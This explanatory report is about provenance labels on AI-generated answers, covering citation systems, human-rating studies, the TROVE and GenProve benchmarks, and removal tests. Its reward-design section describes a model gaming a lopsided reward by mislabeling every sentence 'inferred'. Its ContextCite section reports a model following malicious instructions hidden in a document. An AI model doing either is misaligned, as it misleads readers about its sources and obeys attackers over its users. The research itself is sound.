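| Anthropic's Citations | The writing model picks the passage and software copies it | Cited passages, displayed however the developer chooses | Undefined |
| NotebookLM | Google doesn't specify | Citations that show the exact quote | It still comes from the user's sources |
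| OpenAI's grounding rules for GPT-5.4 | The writing model | Citations, and words marking inferences | The sources directly support it |
| Scholar QA | The writing model | Citations to papers or to "LLM Memory" | It makes no claim that needs a source |

When a model omits a label, the effect depends on which statements the system marks. Under OpenAI's grounding rules, an unlabeled inference looks like a directly supported fact, so the reader has no reason to doubt it. With Citations, a supported claim without its citation looks unsupported, which at worst makes the reader check it unnecessarily. Scholar QA requires marks on both supported claims and inferences, so an unmarked factual claim shows that the model broke its instructions.

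An unmarked sentence in NotebookLM can be well supported. Google explains that if a source is very short, NotebookLM refers to the whole document without quoting a particular passage.

### How often systems follow their rules

The published figures mostly measure whether citations are valid or support the claim, not whether labels are accurate. In Anthropic's announcement of Citations, Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms, reports that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0% after it adopted the feature. This figure comes from a customer's testimonial and combines two kinds of error. Software that copies the cited text should eliminate invented quotations and broken links, but not real quotations that fail to support the claim, which were common in the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues.

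Singh and colleagues compared the citations of Scholar QA with those of four rival research tools. They treated every sentence as a claim and had GPT-4o judge whether the cited text supported it. The scores reflect both how many claims had adequate citations and how many citations were relevant:

| System | Citation score |
|---|---|
| Scholar QA with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.1 |
| Scholar QA with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.1 |
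| STORM | 40.2 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 25.9 |
| PaperQA2 | 25.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 25.2 |

These figures are a poor guide to current tools because the systems date from 2025 or earlier and the researchers were comparing their own product with competitors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than its predecessor on the experts' lists but worse on citations. This fits Anthropic's warning that the model tended to cite less, although Scholar QA used its own prompts.

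The scoring method also works against honest labels. A sentence marked "LLM Memory" has no supporting paper, so it would presumably lower the score as much as an uncited fabrication would. Singh and colleagues don't mention an exception for such sentences. A developer optimizing for this score could be tempted to remove useful background even when the model had labeled it correctly.

Comparing a report with its sources can't verify the memory label either, since a sentence from memory may happen to agree with a retrieved paper.

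Missing inference labels would be easier to count, because a reviewer can compare each sentence with its sources. Companies could estimate how often a model presents an inference as a stated fact by adapting a procedure OpenAI used before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI took a sample of past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and automatically classified behaviors relevant to safety. This procedure would not cover products that other developers build with their own prompts.

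### Effects on users

Google says NotebookLM's citations are for "accuracy, transparency, and trust". An audit can measure accuracy, and a description of the interface shows what users can inspect, but neither shows whether users trust the right statements.

User ratings of Scholar QA don't show whether people noticed the "LLM Memory" label or trusted the labeled sentences any less. During its first nine weeks online, the system received about 30,200 questions and 2,433 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 85% of them positive. At most 8% of the reports received a rating, and people who leave ratings may not be typical.

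Incorrect or missing references were the second most common complaint in the 383 neutral or negative comments that Singh and colleagues read. One user pointed out that the first citation was about rabbits, not rats, getting cholesterol from their diet. A user who didn't open that citation would have missed the mistake and might have given the report a thumbs-up. Good ratings can therefore mean that the answers were sound or that few people checked them.

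## Human ratings of quoted, paraphrased and inferred answers

The ratings that Worledge and colleagues collected in 2024 separate usefulness from support, which a thumbs-up does not. Trained raters first scored how useful an answer seemed, then were timed as they checked its sentences against the cited sources. The answers came from GPT-4 and from Gemini as it was in August and September 2024. Newer models have since replaced both, so the exact figures are dated. The differences between kinds of answer may have held up better, because five of the seven systems worked from the same quotes.

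### Seven systems, mostly built from the same quotes

The researchers used 480 questions from four sets: ordinary Google searches, such searches with "Explain to a third-grader" put in front, questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and medical questions from consumers. The last two sets came with passages known to contain the answer. For the first two, software collected the top 50 Google results, cut them into snippets of about 1,000 characters and kept the ten most relevant.

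GPT-4 then wrote an answer from word-for-word quotes. It did this ten times for each question, and the researchers kept the version with the fewest words outside quotation marks. On average, 82% of the words were quoted. This answer was the starting point for the others:

- *Snippets*: the longer passages containing the quotes, listed as a search engine would list them.
- *Quoted*: the answer just described.
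- *Paraphrased*: GPT-4 reworded each sentence of the quoted answer.
- *Entailed*: GPT-4 also cut unnecessary detail and replaced premises with the conclusion they led to.
- *Abstractive*: GPT-4 could add outside information as well.

For the last three, a further prompt picked out which of the original quotes supported each sentence.

In one of the two remaining systems, GPT-4 answered from memory, and Google's Vertex software then looked for passages that supported each sentence. The other was Gemini with its "double-check response" feature, which attached at most one source to each sentence.

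The entailed answers come closest to the label "inferred", but many of their sentences only shorten or reword a quote.

### What the raters did

The researchers recruited 31 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each had to pass a test and acknowledge personal feedback on it. They scored usefulness from 1 to 3 for the whole answer, with the citations hidden. Then they went through it sentence by sentence, with the cited quotes highlighted in their original context, and made two judgments using the "According to" test:

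- *Citation coverage*: do the cited sources together support everything in the sentence?
- *Citation precision*: does each cited source support at least something in it?

Time to verify was how long a rater took to answer the coverage question for one sentence. Because some people read faster than others, the researchers divided each rater's times by that rater's average for quoted sentences. No rater checked citations for the same question twice, since familiarity would have made the second check faster.

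Two of the raters' instructions probably affected the results. An answer had to be concise to earn the top score for usefulness, which counted against long strings of quotes. Under the guidelines, raters could also trust every quotation to be word for word, so they had to consider its context but didn't have to check its wording.

### Usefulness, support and checking time

The table shows how the answers differed. The last two columns come from the researchers' counts of unsupported sentences.

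| Kind of answer | Average words | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences fully supported | Cited sentences not fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% | 3% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% | 8% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% | 12% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 3.14 | 43% | 30% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 17% | 44% |

The published coverage averages differ slightly (43.4% for GPT-4 with Vertex and 15.0% for Gemini) because they leave out sentences that need no citation.

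Usefulness ratings rose as answers moved away from the wording of the sources. The researchers report an increase of over 200% from the snippets to GPT-4 with Vertex. The largest possible increase on a scale from 1 to 3 is 200%, so they presumably rescaled the scores first. The order of the systems is more informative than the percentage. Snippets scored lowest, quoted answers scored much higher, and entailed answers scored higher still, at about the same level as Gemini's. When a quoted answer had missed the top score, the paraphrased version earned it 65% of the time and the entailed version 90%.

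These ratings measure how useful an answer seemed. The raters often couldn't have known whether it was true, and nobody checked.

Entailed answers achieved most of the possible gain in usefulness over quoted answers, while their coverage was only about five percentage points lower. Gemini's answers seemed about as useful as entailed ones, but the sources fully supported few of their sentences. Most of the unsupported sentences from Gemini and from GPT-4 with Vertex had no citation. Both systems could add sources after writing an answer, and finding support for a finished sentence is harder than writing one from a quote.

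Rewording the quotes increased checking time by over 40%. Sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex took up to three times as long to check as quoted ones. They also had the most citations to read, so the threefold figure doesn't measure the effect of inference alone. But the number of citations can't explain the whole increase, because Gemini's sentences had only one each and still took longer than any of the answers built from quotes. Checking time still rose when the researchers counted only sentences that the sources supported.

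Entailed answers were about 40% shorter than quoted ones and had fewer sentences to check, but each sentence took longer, so checking a whole answer took at least as long.

The quote-based systems also sometimes declined to answer. They did so 44 times on 300 questions that relied on a web search, usually because the search had found nothing suitable, but never on 300 questions that came with good passages. How often a quote-only policy leaves users without an answer therefore depends heavily on the search.

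The researchers reviewed 136 citations that raters had marked as imprecise and disagreed with 48 of the verdicts, including 13 of the 16 on quoted answers. The other three quoted answers had real errors, all of them quotes taken out of context. In one, GPT-4 answered a question about India's constitution by quoting "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The source was a multiple-choice quiz that offered this statement for students to assess.

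There is also less evidence for GPT-4 with Vertex and Gemini. The researchers tested these systems' citations in a second round, a month after the first, and only 14 of the original raters took part.

### Two film directors

One question asked whether the directors of *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four sentences from the sources:

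1. *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* is an Argentine film by Enrique Dawi.
2. Dawi was an Argentine director and screenwriter.
3. *Joy Division* is a British, German and Hungarian film by Reg Traviss.
4. Traviss is a British director and writer.

These facts are enough to conclude "no", but the answer doesn't include that conclusion. The reader has to pick out the second and fourth sentences and compare them.

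The paraphrased answer didn't say "no" either, and it made the comparison harder. It credited Dawi with contributions to Argentine cinema and said Traviss was known for his work in the British film industry, but a French director could have done either. The rewording removed the two most important facts and made the answer slightly longer.

The entailed answer was a one-sentence "No" with the explanation that an Argentine had directed the first film and a British filmmaker the second. Across this set of questions, raters found quoted and paraphrased answers equally useful, and found answers more useful only when GPT-4 could draw the conclusion.

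The entailed sentence didn't cite the second quote, which gives Dawi's nationality. A good label would have been "Inferred from quotes 2 and 4, taking each director's nationality as the country he comes from."

An inference can also fail when its premises are right. When asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier, Gemini chose Vincent Ward's film, even though its answer gave his birth year as 1956 and the other director's as 1937. The researchers list this among the answers with low usefulness, so the raters seem to have caught the error, which they could do because the answer included both dates.

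### Shorter answers and simpler words

The medical questions also gained little from paraphrase and more from entailed answers, but for a different reason. For example, someone asked how often to check their blood sugar if they had diabetes. The quoted answer combined nine quotes, about 140 words in all, and included details such as putting a drop of blood on a test strip. The entailed answer covered the same subjects in about half the length, mostly by summarizing, with little reasoning from one fact to another.

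Summarizing also lost information. The first quote said that people with diabetes may need to check "throughout the day", the closest the quotes come to a direct answer. The entailed version left this out, and its advice was to test as often as the doctor recommends. It also left out the doctor's discretion over a second test, which made one of its sentences stronger than the source.

For the third-grade questions, usefulness improved at each step from quoted to paraphrased to entailed. A child is unlikely to know the word "bicameral", which appeared in the quoted answer about how the Episcopal Church governs itself. But simpler wording can also change a claim. According to the source, the church emphasizes "shared authority". The entailed answer cited that source for the claim that church members work together "to make sure everyone agrees", although people who share authority can still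 outvote each other.

The researchers classified why quoted answers fell short of the top score. An answer could have more than one problem.

| Questions | Answers reviewed | Too long | Facts but no conclusion | Unsuitable style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 40 | 37.5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| For a third-grader | 39 | 43.6% | 7.7% | 71.8% |
| Several facts combined | 40 | 62.5% | 52.5% | 0% |
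| Medical | 25 | 80% | 8% | 0% |

Missing conclusions were common only on questions that called for reasoning, which could not be answered adequately without an inference. On other questions, a quote-only policy mostly made answers long or hard to read. A system that could paraphrase and shorten would fix much of that without drawing inferences.

Worledge and colleagues therefore recommend different kinds of answer for different tasks. Quotes suit lawyers searching case documents, because the lawyers will make the argument themselves. Simplifying a medical record for a patient requires paraphrase or entailment, though the researchers think an expert should still check the result. They also suggest using quotes for the most important claims in an answer and freer writing for the rest.

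### What labels could add

No answer in the study carried a label such as "inferred" or "paraphrased", so the raters had to work out how each sentence related to its source. Quotation marks were the closest thing to a label, because the guidelines guaranteed that everything inside them was exact. That guarantee may explain some of the time saved on quoted sentences.

Judging by the figures in the table, labels could help readers decide which sentences to check first, because checking quotes would turn up the fewest problems in a given time. A reader with time to check 100 quoted sentences that carry citations would find about three that the sources don't fully support. In the same time, the reader could check about 70 paraphrased sentences and find about six. Even if entailed sentences took three times as long to check as quoted ones, the slowest rate in the study, the reader could check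 33 and find about four.

Quoted sentences that lacked full support usually had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. Entailed sentences that lacked full support usually had a citation that supported only part of the claim. A reader has to open the source and compare the details to notice this, so a warning would be more useful for entailed sentences.

This calculation assumes that the labels are correct and that people check at all. The raters were paid to check every sentence, but ordinary readers may not check any.

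### Later studies

Later research on newer systems shows no clear sign that Google's answers have become better supported by their sources. Oumi, an AI company, analyzed the AI Overviews that appear above Google's search results and found that about nine in ten were accurate, but about half contained facts that the cited sources did not support. Accuracy improved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages failed to fully back rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. These figures show that a correct answer can have inadequate citations, but they can't be compared directly with the 15.0% of sentences in 2024 because they count whole answers from a different product.

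People's preferences remain a poor guide to whether sources support an answer's claims. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared two answers to their own questions. Answers with more citations tended to win. In a sample of about 800 conversations, an AI judge sorted the citations by whether they supported the claim. Supporting citations were associated with a higher chance of winning (a coefficient of 0.285 in the statistical model), but the association was almost as strong for irrelevant ones (0.273). These correlations don't prove that the citations influenced the votes.

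Experts may be less impressed by a large number of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons by researchers who had access to the cited papers. These researchers slightly preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations overall. The two studies differ in their questions as well as their voters, so expertise is only one possible explanation.

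Automatic tests also show a trade-off between exact wording and readability. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a method that mixes quotes with generated text copied the quotes exactly at least 98% of the time. An older method scored well on fluency even when its supposed quotes weren't exact. *SafeLLM* (2026) compared ways of answering from safety guidelines and found that the most cautious ones were more precise but systematically left out information.

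The entailed answers in 2024 kept their coverage partly because every citation led back to an original quote. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) tested citations without that link. One program summarized the retrieved passages, and a small model answered from the summary and cited it. On a precision scale from 0 to 1, the citations scored 0.86 against the summary but only 0.12 against the original passages. When a program selected sentences from the passages without rewriting them, precision against the originals was 0.49. The same automatic checker searched for the original passages and judged them, and may have missed real support, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, a label such as "paraphrased from Source 1" would be misleading if the model had been given only a summary of Source 1.

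Checking time depends on how the evidence is displayed as well as on the kind of statement. The raters in 2024 saw the relevant quote highlighted. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators had to look through up to ten web pages for each claim, and a judgment took about three minutes. *LAQuer* (2025) lets readers select a few words of an answer and ask for their source, so they have much less text to read. *HANSEL* (2026) puts interactive evidence beside the answers of AI agents that browse the web. Among people who reached the correct answer, those using HANSEL were faster and reported less effort. They finished without leaving the page in 23 of 46 trials, compared with 2 of 42 trials without HANSEL.

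Faster checking isn't always more accurate, though. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a model had answered math and reading questions correctly. They took nearly 25% less time when the model had highlighted the facts it relied on. With highlights, they recognized 84% of the correct answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, and the highlights made them more inclined to believe an answer was right. A label that makes an inference quicker to check could also make readers more inclined to believe it, so studies should measure both the time readers take to verify answers and the errors they miss.

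## Benchmarks: which labels models get right

The raters in the study by Worledge's team had to work out which sentences were inferences. A system can do that for them only if its labels are usually right. Two benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing models, measure how accurate such labels are. In TROVE, a model labels an existing text, while in GenProve it labels its own answer as it writes. Both use the labels quotation, compression and inference, but define them somewhat differently.

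### Labeling a finished text

In TROVE, Zhu and colleagues had models find the sources of each of 5,199 sentences and name the relations, the same task their annotators did.

The team tested 11 models in two ways. The models either read the documents directly or received a shortlist of sentences picked by search programs. The team scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's links that are right) with recall (the share of the correct links it found). A perfect score is 100.

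The table gives results for four of the models, using the shortlist. The overall score also includes a second way of averaging, which gives similar figures.

| Model | Finding the source sentences | Naming the relation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.7 | 36.9 | 49.0 |
| Kimi | 62.3 | 34.1 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.0 | 28.1 | 40.7 |

Some models depended heavily on the shortlist. Without it, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 9.6 overall, while GPT-4o still scored 44.9. A wrong label can therefore result from a poor search as well as from misjudging the relation.

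But search errors don't explain all the wrong labels. About 73% of GPT-4o's links pointed to a correct source sentence, and about 43% also had the right relation label. This suggests GPT-4o chose the right label for a little under 60% of the links that pointed to a correct sentence.

GPT-4o's most worrying mistake was labeling inferences as compression. Of the 672 inferences in the comparison, it labeled 299 correctly and 311 as compression. If it did this with the conclusion that Mara Lind was not in the trial, a reader would think the sources contained a longer version of it and would have no reason to look for a hidden assumption. GPT-4o also labeled 533 quotations as compression, which is less harmful because the source does contain the statement.

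Some of this confusion comes from the labels, since trained annotators agreed only moderately on them. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it proposed the labels that the annotators then corrected, but Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored slightly higher.

### Training a model to label its own answer

In *GenProve*, a model gives the evidence for each sentence it writes as triples of a document, a sentence in that document and a relation. For the conclusion about Lind, one triple would be (Source 1, sentence 1, inference).

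The researchers started from a public collection of questions, each with several documents and a long answer. GPT-4o proposed triples for every sentence of the answers. Three annotators removed malformed examples, then three experts checked the evidence and labels. This produced 22,634 examples, averaging 7.6 triples per answer.

Training started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and had two stages. In the first, supervised stage, the model learned to reproduce 12,540 reference answers with their triples, which mainly taught it the format. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it wrote several answers to each of 5,256 other questions. Software scored the answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

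The score was a weighted sum of two rewards:

- *Content reward*: For each sentence the model wrote, software finds the most similar sentence in the reference answer and measures how much of its wording they share, in the same order. If even the best match is too different, the sentence scores zero. The reward is the average over the model's sentences.
- *Provenance reward*: For each reference sentence, software finds the most similar sentence the model wrote and compares their triples using F1. Again, a poor match scores zero. The reward is the average over the reference sentences, so leaving one out lowers it.

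### A worked score

Suppose the reference answer says that Lind was not in the trial and gives two triples:

- (Source 1, sentence 1, inference)
- (Source 2, sentence 1, inference)

The model writes the same sentence but gives three triples:

- (Source 1, sentence 1, inference)
- (Source 2, sentence 1, quotation)
- (Source 2, sentence 2, inference)

Only the first one matches exactly. Precision is therefore 1/3 and recall is 1/2, which gives:

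F1 = (2 × 1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4

The second triple has the right sentence but the wrong relation. If the model had written "inference" there, precision would be 2/3, recall 1 and F1 0.8. The wrong label cut F1 in half, to 0.4, just as citing the wrong document would have.

### Quotation is easiest, inference hardest

The researchers tested the trained model and 14 others on 4,838 new questions. Three experts also rated the labels in a sample of 200 questions, scoring them from 0 to 5 for each relation.

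| Model | F1 | Quotation (0–5) | Compression (0–5) | Inference (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 32.5 | 3.36 | 0.82 | 1.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 3.59 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| GenProve | 51.2 | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |

All five models did best on quotation, and four did worst on inference. Even the trained model scored below 2 out of 5 on inference, the label readers most need.

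The inference ratings are hard to interpret, though. If the reference answer used a label and the model didn't, the experts had to give a zero. A model that answered entirely in quotations could therefore get a zero for inference even though it left no inference unlabeled. TROVE avoids this problem because every model labels the same text.

GenProve was trained on thousands of examples with the same kind of labels, while the other models had only instructions and one example. So its lead over GPT-5 also doesn't show that a small model understands evidence better than a large one. Supervised training raised GenProve's F1 from 32.5 to 50.5, and reinforcement learning added less than one point.

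GPT-5's F1 was less than half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which is puzzling because nearly all of GPT-5's answers followed the required format and the experts rated its evidence and labels overall about as highly as Gemini's (3.17 against 3.23). The experts may have accepted evidence that differed from the reference. An AI judge rated both models lower, giving GPT-5 2.34 and Gemini 3.02.

### Better labels, worse answers

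The researchers also retrained the model with parts of the procedure removed. In the table, BLEU measures how much wording the answer shares with the reference, and the AI judge's rating combines text quality and label quality.

| Training | F1 | BLEU | AI judge (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 51.2 | 42.2 | 3.14 |
| Provenance reward only | 60.3 | 24.6 | 2.71 |
| Content reward only | 24.7 | 11.9 | 2.20 |
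| Supervised stage only | 50.5 | 41.8 | 2.62 |

Without the content reward, F1 rose by nine points, but the answers shared much less wording with the reference. The drop in shared wording could just reflect different phrasing, but the judge's rating also fell, even though four of its five parts concern evidence and labels. Either the text became much worse, or the judge's assessment of the labels did not match F1.

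The formula may explain this. The provenance reward is an average over the reference sentences, so extra sentences in the model's answer don't lower it. A model can write a long, rambling answer and still score well if each reference sentence has a similar sentence in the answer with the right triples. Another measure, which gives more credit for covering the reference's content, fell only slightly, from 59.4 to 55.0. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

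The content reward has the opposite weakness. It averages over the sentences the model writes, so a model can score well by writing only one or two safe sentences. A developer who compared only the label scores would choose the version with an F1 of 60.3 without noticing how the answers had changed.

### Later tests

Some of the same researchers have since extended the three labels to other tasks. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images using tools such as a text reader, a calculator and a search engine. For each sentence, the model names the tool result it relied on and how the sentence relates to it.

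Their reward is stricter than GenProve's. For every piece of evidence, a verifier checks that the model used the tool, that the evidence is authentic, and that the stated relation fits. If any check fails, the whole answer scores zero, even if it is correct. F1 was 70.7 after supervised training and 90.5 after reinforcement learning.

This suggests that training can improve labels a lot, but the figures aren't comparable with GenProve's 51.2, because a model that has called two or three tools has far fewer places to look for evidence than one with several documents. The team also used AI judges to filter the data and check the evidence, so the model may partly have learned what such judges accept. Yu and colleagues did not score any commercial model's labels.

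*VisProve* (November 2026) tests labels on images of scientific papers. A model must mark the region of the page that supports its answer and name the relation. The trained model's F1 was only 5.5, compared with 3.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These low scores mostly reflect the difficulty of marking the right region. On answers where the trained model had found exactly the right pages, it scored 9.7 for regions alone and 9.2 when the relation also had to match. The labels were also easier to guess because 77% of the regions were quotations.

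GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest flagship model that any of these four projects tested on labeling. The VisProve researchers used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol to propose their reference labels but didn't test it. Current models may label inferences much better than these scores suggest.

### What exact matching misses

GenProve's F1 score gives no credit for valid evidence that differs from the reference. Suppose a third document also said that the trial enrolled only adults. If the model cited that document instead of Source 1 and labeled both links "inference", its F1 would be 0.5, even though its answer contained no errors. VisProve acknowledges the same problem with regions of a page.

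The reference labels also come partly from GPT-4o. Experts reviewed them, but a reviewer may accept a borderline label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. A model that labels borderline cases as GPT-4o does could then score higher than one that makes different but equally reasonable choices. *GenProve* warns that such bias may remain, particularly for inference.

A more serious gap is that neither benchmark includes the riskiest statements, which are those that don't come from the sources. GenProve instructs the model to answer only from the documents, and its experts removed reference answers that relied on outside facts. If a model added from its own knowledge that trials often exclude minors because of consent rules, none of GenProve's three labels would fit. TROVE's texts come from existing datasets and contain no fabricated claims. A model could get a perfect score on either test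 and still present its own knowledge as something it had read.

To test an own-knowledge label, researchers have to know where each claim came from. The pipeline in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) creates pairs of examples in which the model can get the answer from only one place, either the supplied text or its memory, so the correct label is clear.

In ordinary use, the same fact is often both in the supplied documents and in the model's stored knowledge. Abbas and colleagues found that even for claims their test traced to the documents, models could produce the same value without any documents in 10% to 60% of cases. Such claims may have no single correct label. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), every method for tracing an answer to its source performed near chance at distinguishing the supplied text from stored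 knowledge.

### Why a model might mark everything "inferred"

A developer who trains a model to use labels has to decide how to score mistakes. It may seem fair to deduct less for a false statement if the model marked it "inferred", because the label warned the reader. These invented scores follow that idea:

| Label | Statement is correct | Statement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Stated in the source" | +1 | −4 |
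| "Inferred" | +1 | −1 |

Let *p* be the chance that a statement is correct. The average score is then:

- "Stated in the source": *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4
- "Inferred": *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

The label "inferred" scores 3(1 − *p*) higher on average than "stated in the source", unless the statement is certain to be correct, in which case they tie. For a statement with a 95% chance of being correct, the average scores are 0.90 for "inferred" and 0.75 for "stated in the source". The model therefore scores best by marking every sentence "inferred", even those it copied from a document, which makes the label useless to readers.

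Lowering the reward for a correct inference from 1 to 0.5 doesn't solve this. The model would then do best by writing "stated in the source" whenever it was more than about 86% confident, and "inferred" otherwise. It would label safe inferences as stated and doubtful paraphrases as inferred, so the label would show the model's confidence instead of the statement's relation to its source.

A better solution is to check the label separately and deduct points for an error in either direction. The next table shows the average scores for a statement that is 95% likely to be correct, using the original scores and a 4-point deduction for a wrong label.

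| What the statement is | Label | Score without the check | Score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the source | "Stated in the source" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Stated in the source | "Inferred" | 0.90 | −3.10 |
| Inferred | "Stated in the source" | 0.75 | −3.25 |
| Inferred | "Inferred" | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The accurate label now scores best in both cases. Checking only for unmarked inferences would not be enough, because a model that marked everything "inferred" would always pass.

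The deduction has to be larger than the most the model could gain from a false label, which is 3 points here, and larger still if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose a copied statement has only a 50% chance of being correct, perhaps because the model is unsure it has the right passage. Marking it "inferred" gains 1.5 points on average. If the checker misjudges 35% of labels, the model loses an average of 1.4 points for an accurate label and 2.6 for a false one. That difference of 1.2 points is less than the 1.5 gained, so the model still scores higher on average with the false label.

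An AI checker could plausibly have an error rate that high, since GPT-4o recognized fewer than half of TROVE's inferences. A developer could raise the deduction, or accept either label when human annotators disagree about a sentence.

GenProve's F1 already penalizes labeling a quotation as an inference as well as the reverse, because either error loses a match. TRACER's check may be less reliable here. It tests whether the stated relation fits, and a lenient judge could accept "inference" for a quotation, since every statement follows from itself. Researchers would have to test whether models overuse "inferred" under a lopsided reward. In TROVE, GPT-4o overused a different label, "compression", and was not rewarded for doing so.

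### Training a model to know less

Another way to keep a model's own knowledge out of its answers is to give it less knowledge. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained models on text in which software had replaced the names of people, places, organizations and other entities with placeholders, so "Barack Obama was born in" might become "Person74 was born in". The model can still learn how sentences about birthplaces work, but not where Obama was born.

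The software left numbers and dates in place and missed about 10% to 13% of the names. When someone uses the model, the software replaces the names in the question and documents, then restores them in the answer.

The team trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the original text and one on the same text with the names hidden, keeping everything else the same. They also gave both models extra training for each test. The table compares models with 1.7 billion parameters. All but the last two rows use questions that people had typed into Google.

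| Measure | Ordinary model | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Score when answering from retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Declined to answer from retrieved passages | 11% | 19% |
| Unsupported answers when the model could choose to search | 21.5% | 13.2% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.115 | 0.083 |
| Facts recalled without documents | 27.3% | 2.1% |

The model trained with names hidden also searched more often, for 56% of the questions instead of 41%. Hiding random words rather than names raised the first score only to 36.9, so harder-to-predict training text does not explain the whole improvement.

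The main drawback is the loss of recall. Cohen and colleagues expect an ordinary model to keep an advantage when a search finds nothing useful. That matters little under a quote-only policy, because the system should stay silent in that case anyway. Under a labeling policy, the loss removes background that readers may want, such as the introductions that Scholar QA's developers added after their quotes-only version failed.

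Developers also can't easily convert a model they already have. When the team took an ordinary model and continued its training on text with hidden names, recall without documents fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. Training from scratch with hidden names brought it down to 2.9%. It is unclear whether the gains would last at a larger scale, because these models were trained on at most 20 billion tokens (pieces of words), while leading models are trained on trillions.

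Hiding names does not remove general knowledge either. The models trained with names hidden did better than ordinary ones on common-sense tests, so they had still learned a good deal about how the world works. The remark that trials often exclude minors because of consent rules contains no names, so such a model could have learned it and added it to the answer about Lind.

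## Removal experiments: does the label match what the answer depended on?

A removal test, which takes a source away and runs the model again, can check a label such as "Inferred from Sources 1 and 2". Suppose the model gives that label to its conclusion that Mara Lind was not in the clinical trial, and Source 2 gives her age. If the model still reaches this conclusion without Source 2, the conclusion didn't depend on that source, but if it replies that it can't tell, the conclusion did depend on it.

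This removal test doesn't need reference labels like those TROVE and GenProve rely on, because researchers compare the model only with itself. It also covers claims from the model's own knowledge, which those benchmarks leave out.

A single rerun can mislead, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. Researchers can run the model several times without the source and count how often it gives the original answer. If they have access to the model's probabilities, they can instead measure how much less likely the original answer becomes when the source is removed.

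### Scoring every sentence of a source

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measured probabilities in this way for every sentence the model had received. Removing one sentence at a time would take as many runs as there are sentences, and one Wikipedia article in their data had 872. ContextCite therefore removes many at once:

1. Before each run, software keeps or drops every sentence at random, with equal chances.
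2. The model computes the probability *p* of writing the original statement from the sentences that remain. Software converts *p* to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit.
3. After 32 runs, software fits a linear formula to the results:

log-odds ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*₁ is 1 if the first sentence stayed in and 0 if it didn't, and so on for all *n* sentences. The weight *w*₁ is the first sentence's score, an estimate of how much its presence raises the log-odds of the statement.

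Normally, 32 measurements would be far too few to estimate a hundred weights. The method works because most statements depend on only a few sentences, so the software can favor formulas in which most weights are zero. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to identify which two of the 98 sentences the statement depended on.

To check the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the statement fell. They used two small open models on questions about Wikipedia articles and on news summaries. ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including one that picked the sentences most similar to the statement.

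A removal test can also find sources that a check for support would miss. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, no source supports the claim, but ContextCite can still identify the misread sentence. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in a document and the model followed them, ContextCite gave those instructions the highest score more than 95% of the time.

The method can miss the sources behind an inference because it keeps the earlier part of the answer in place when it removes sources. Cohen-Wang's team give the example of an answer that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite may find no source for the second sentence, since the first already supplies the year. The answer about Lind likewise states that the trial enrolled only adults and that she was 15 before it concludes that she was not in the trial. If both sources were removed, those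 two statements would remain, and the conclusion could look like the model's own knowledge.

### Cheaper estimates

ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, so later methods try to predict the effect of a removal instead of carrying it out. Most use attention weights, which are numbers that control how much a model draws on each earlier word as it writes. The model computes these weights anyway, so using them adds almost no computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a program to combine the weights into a prediction, with results comparable to those of much slower methods. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) does something similar for regions of an image.

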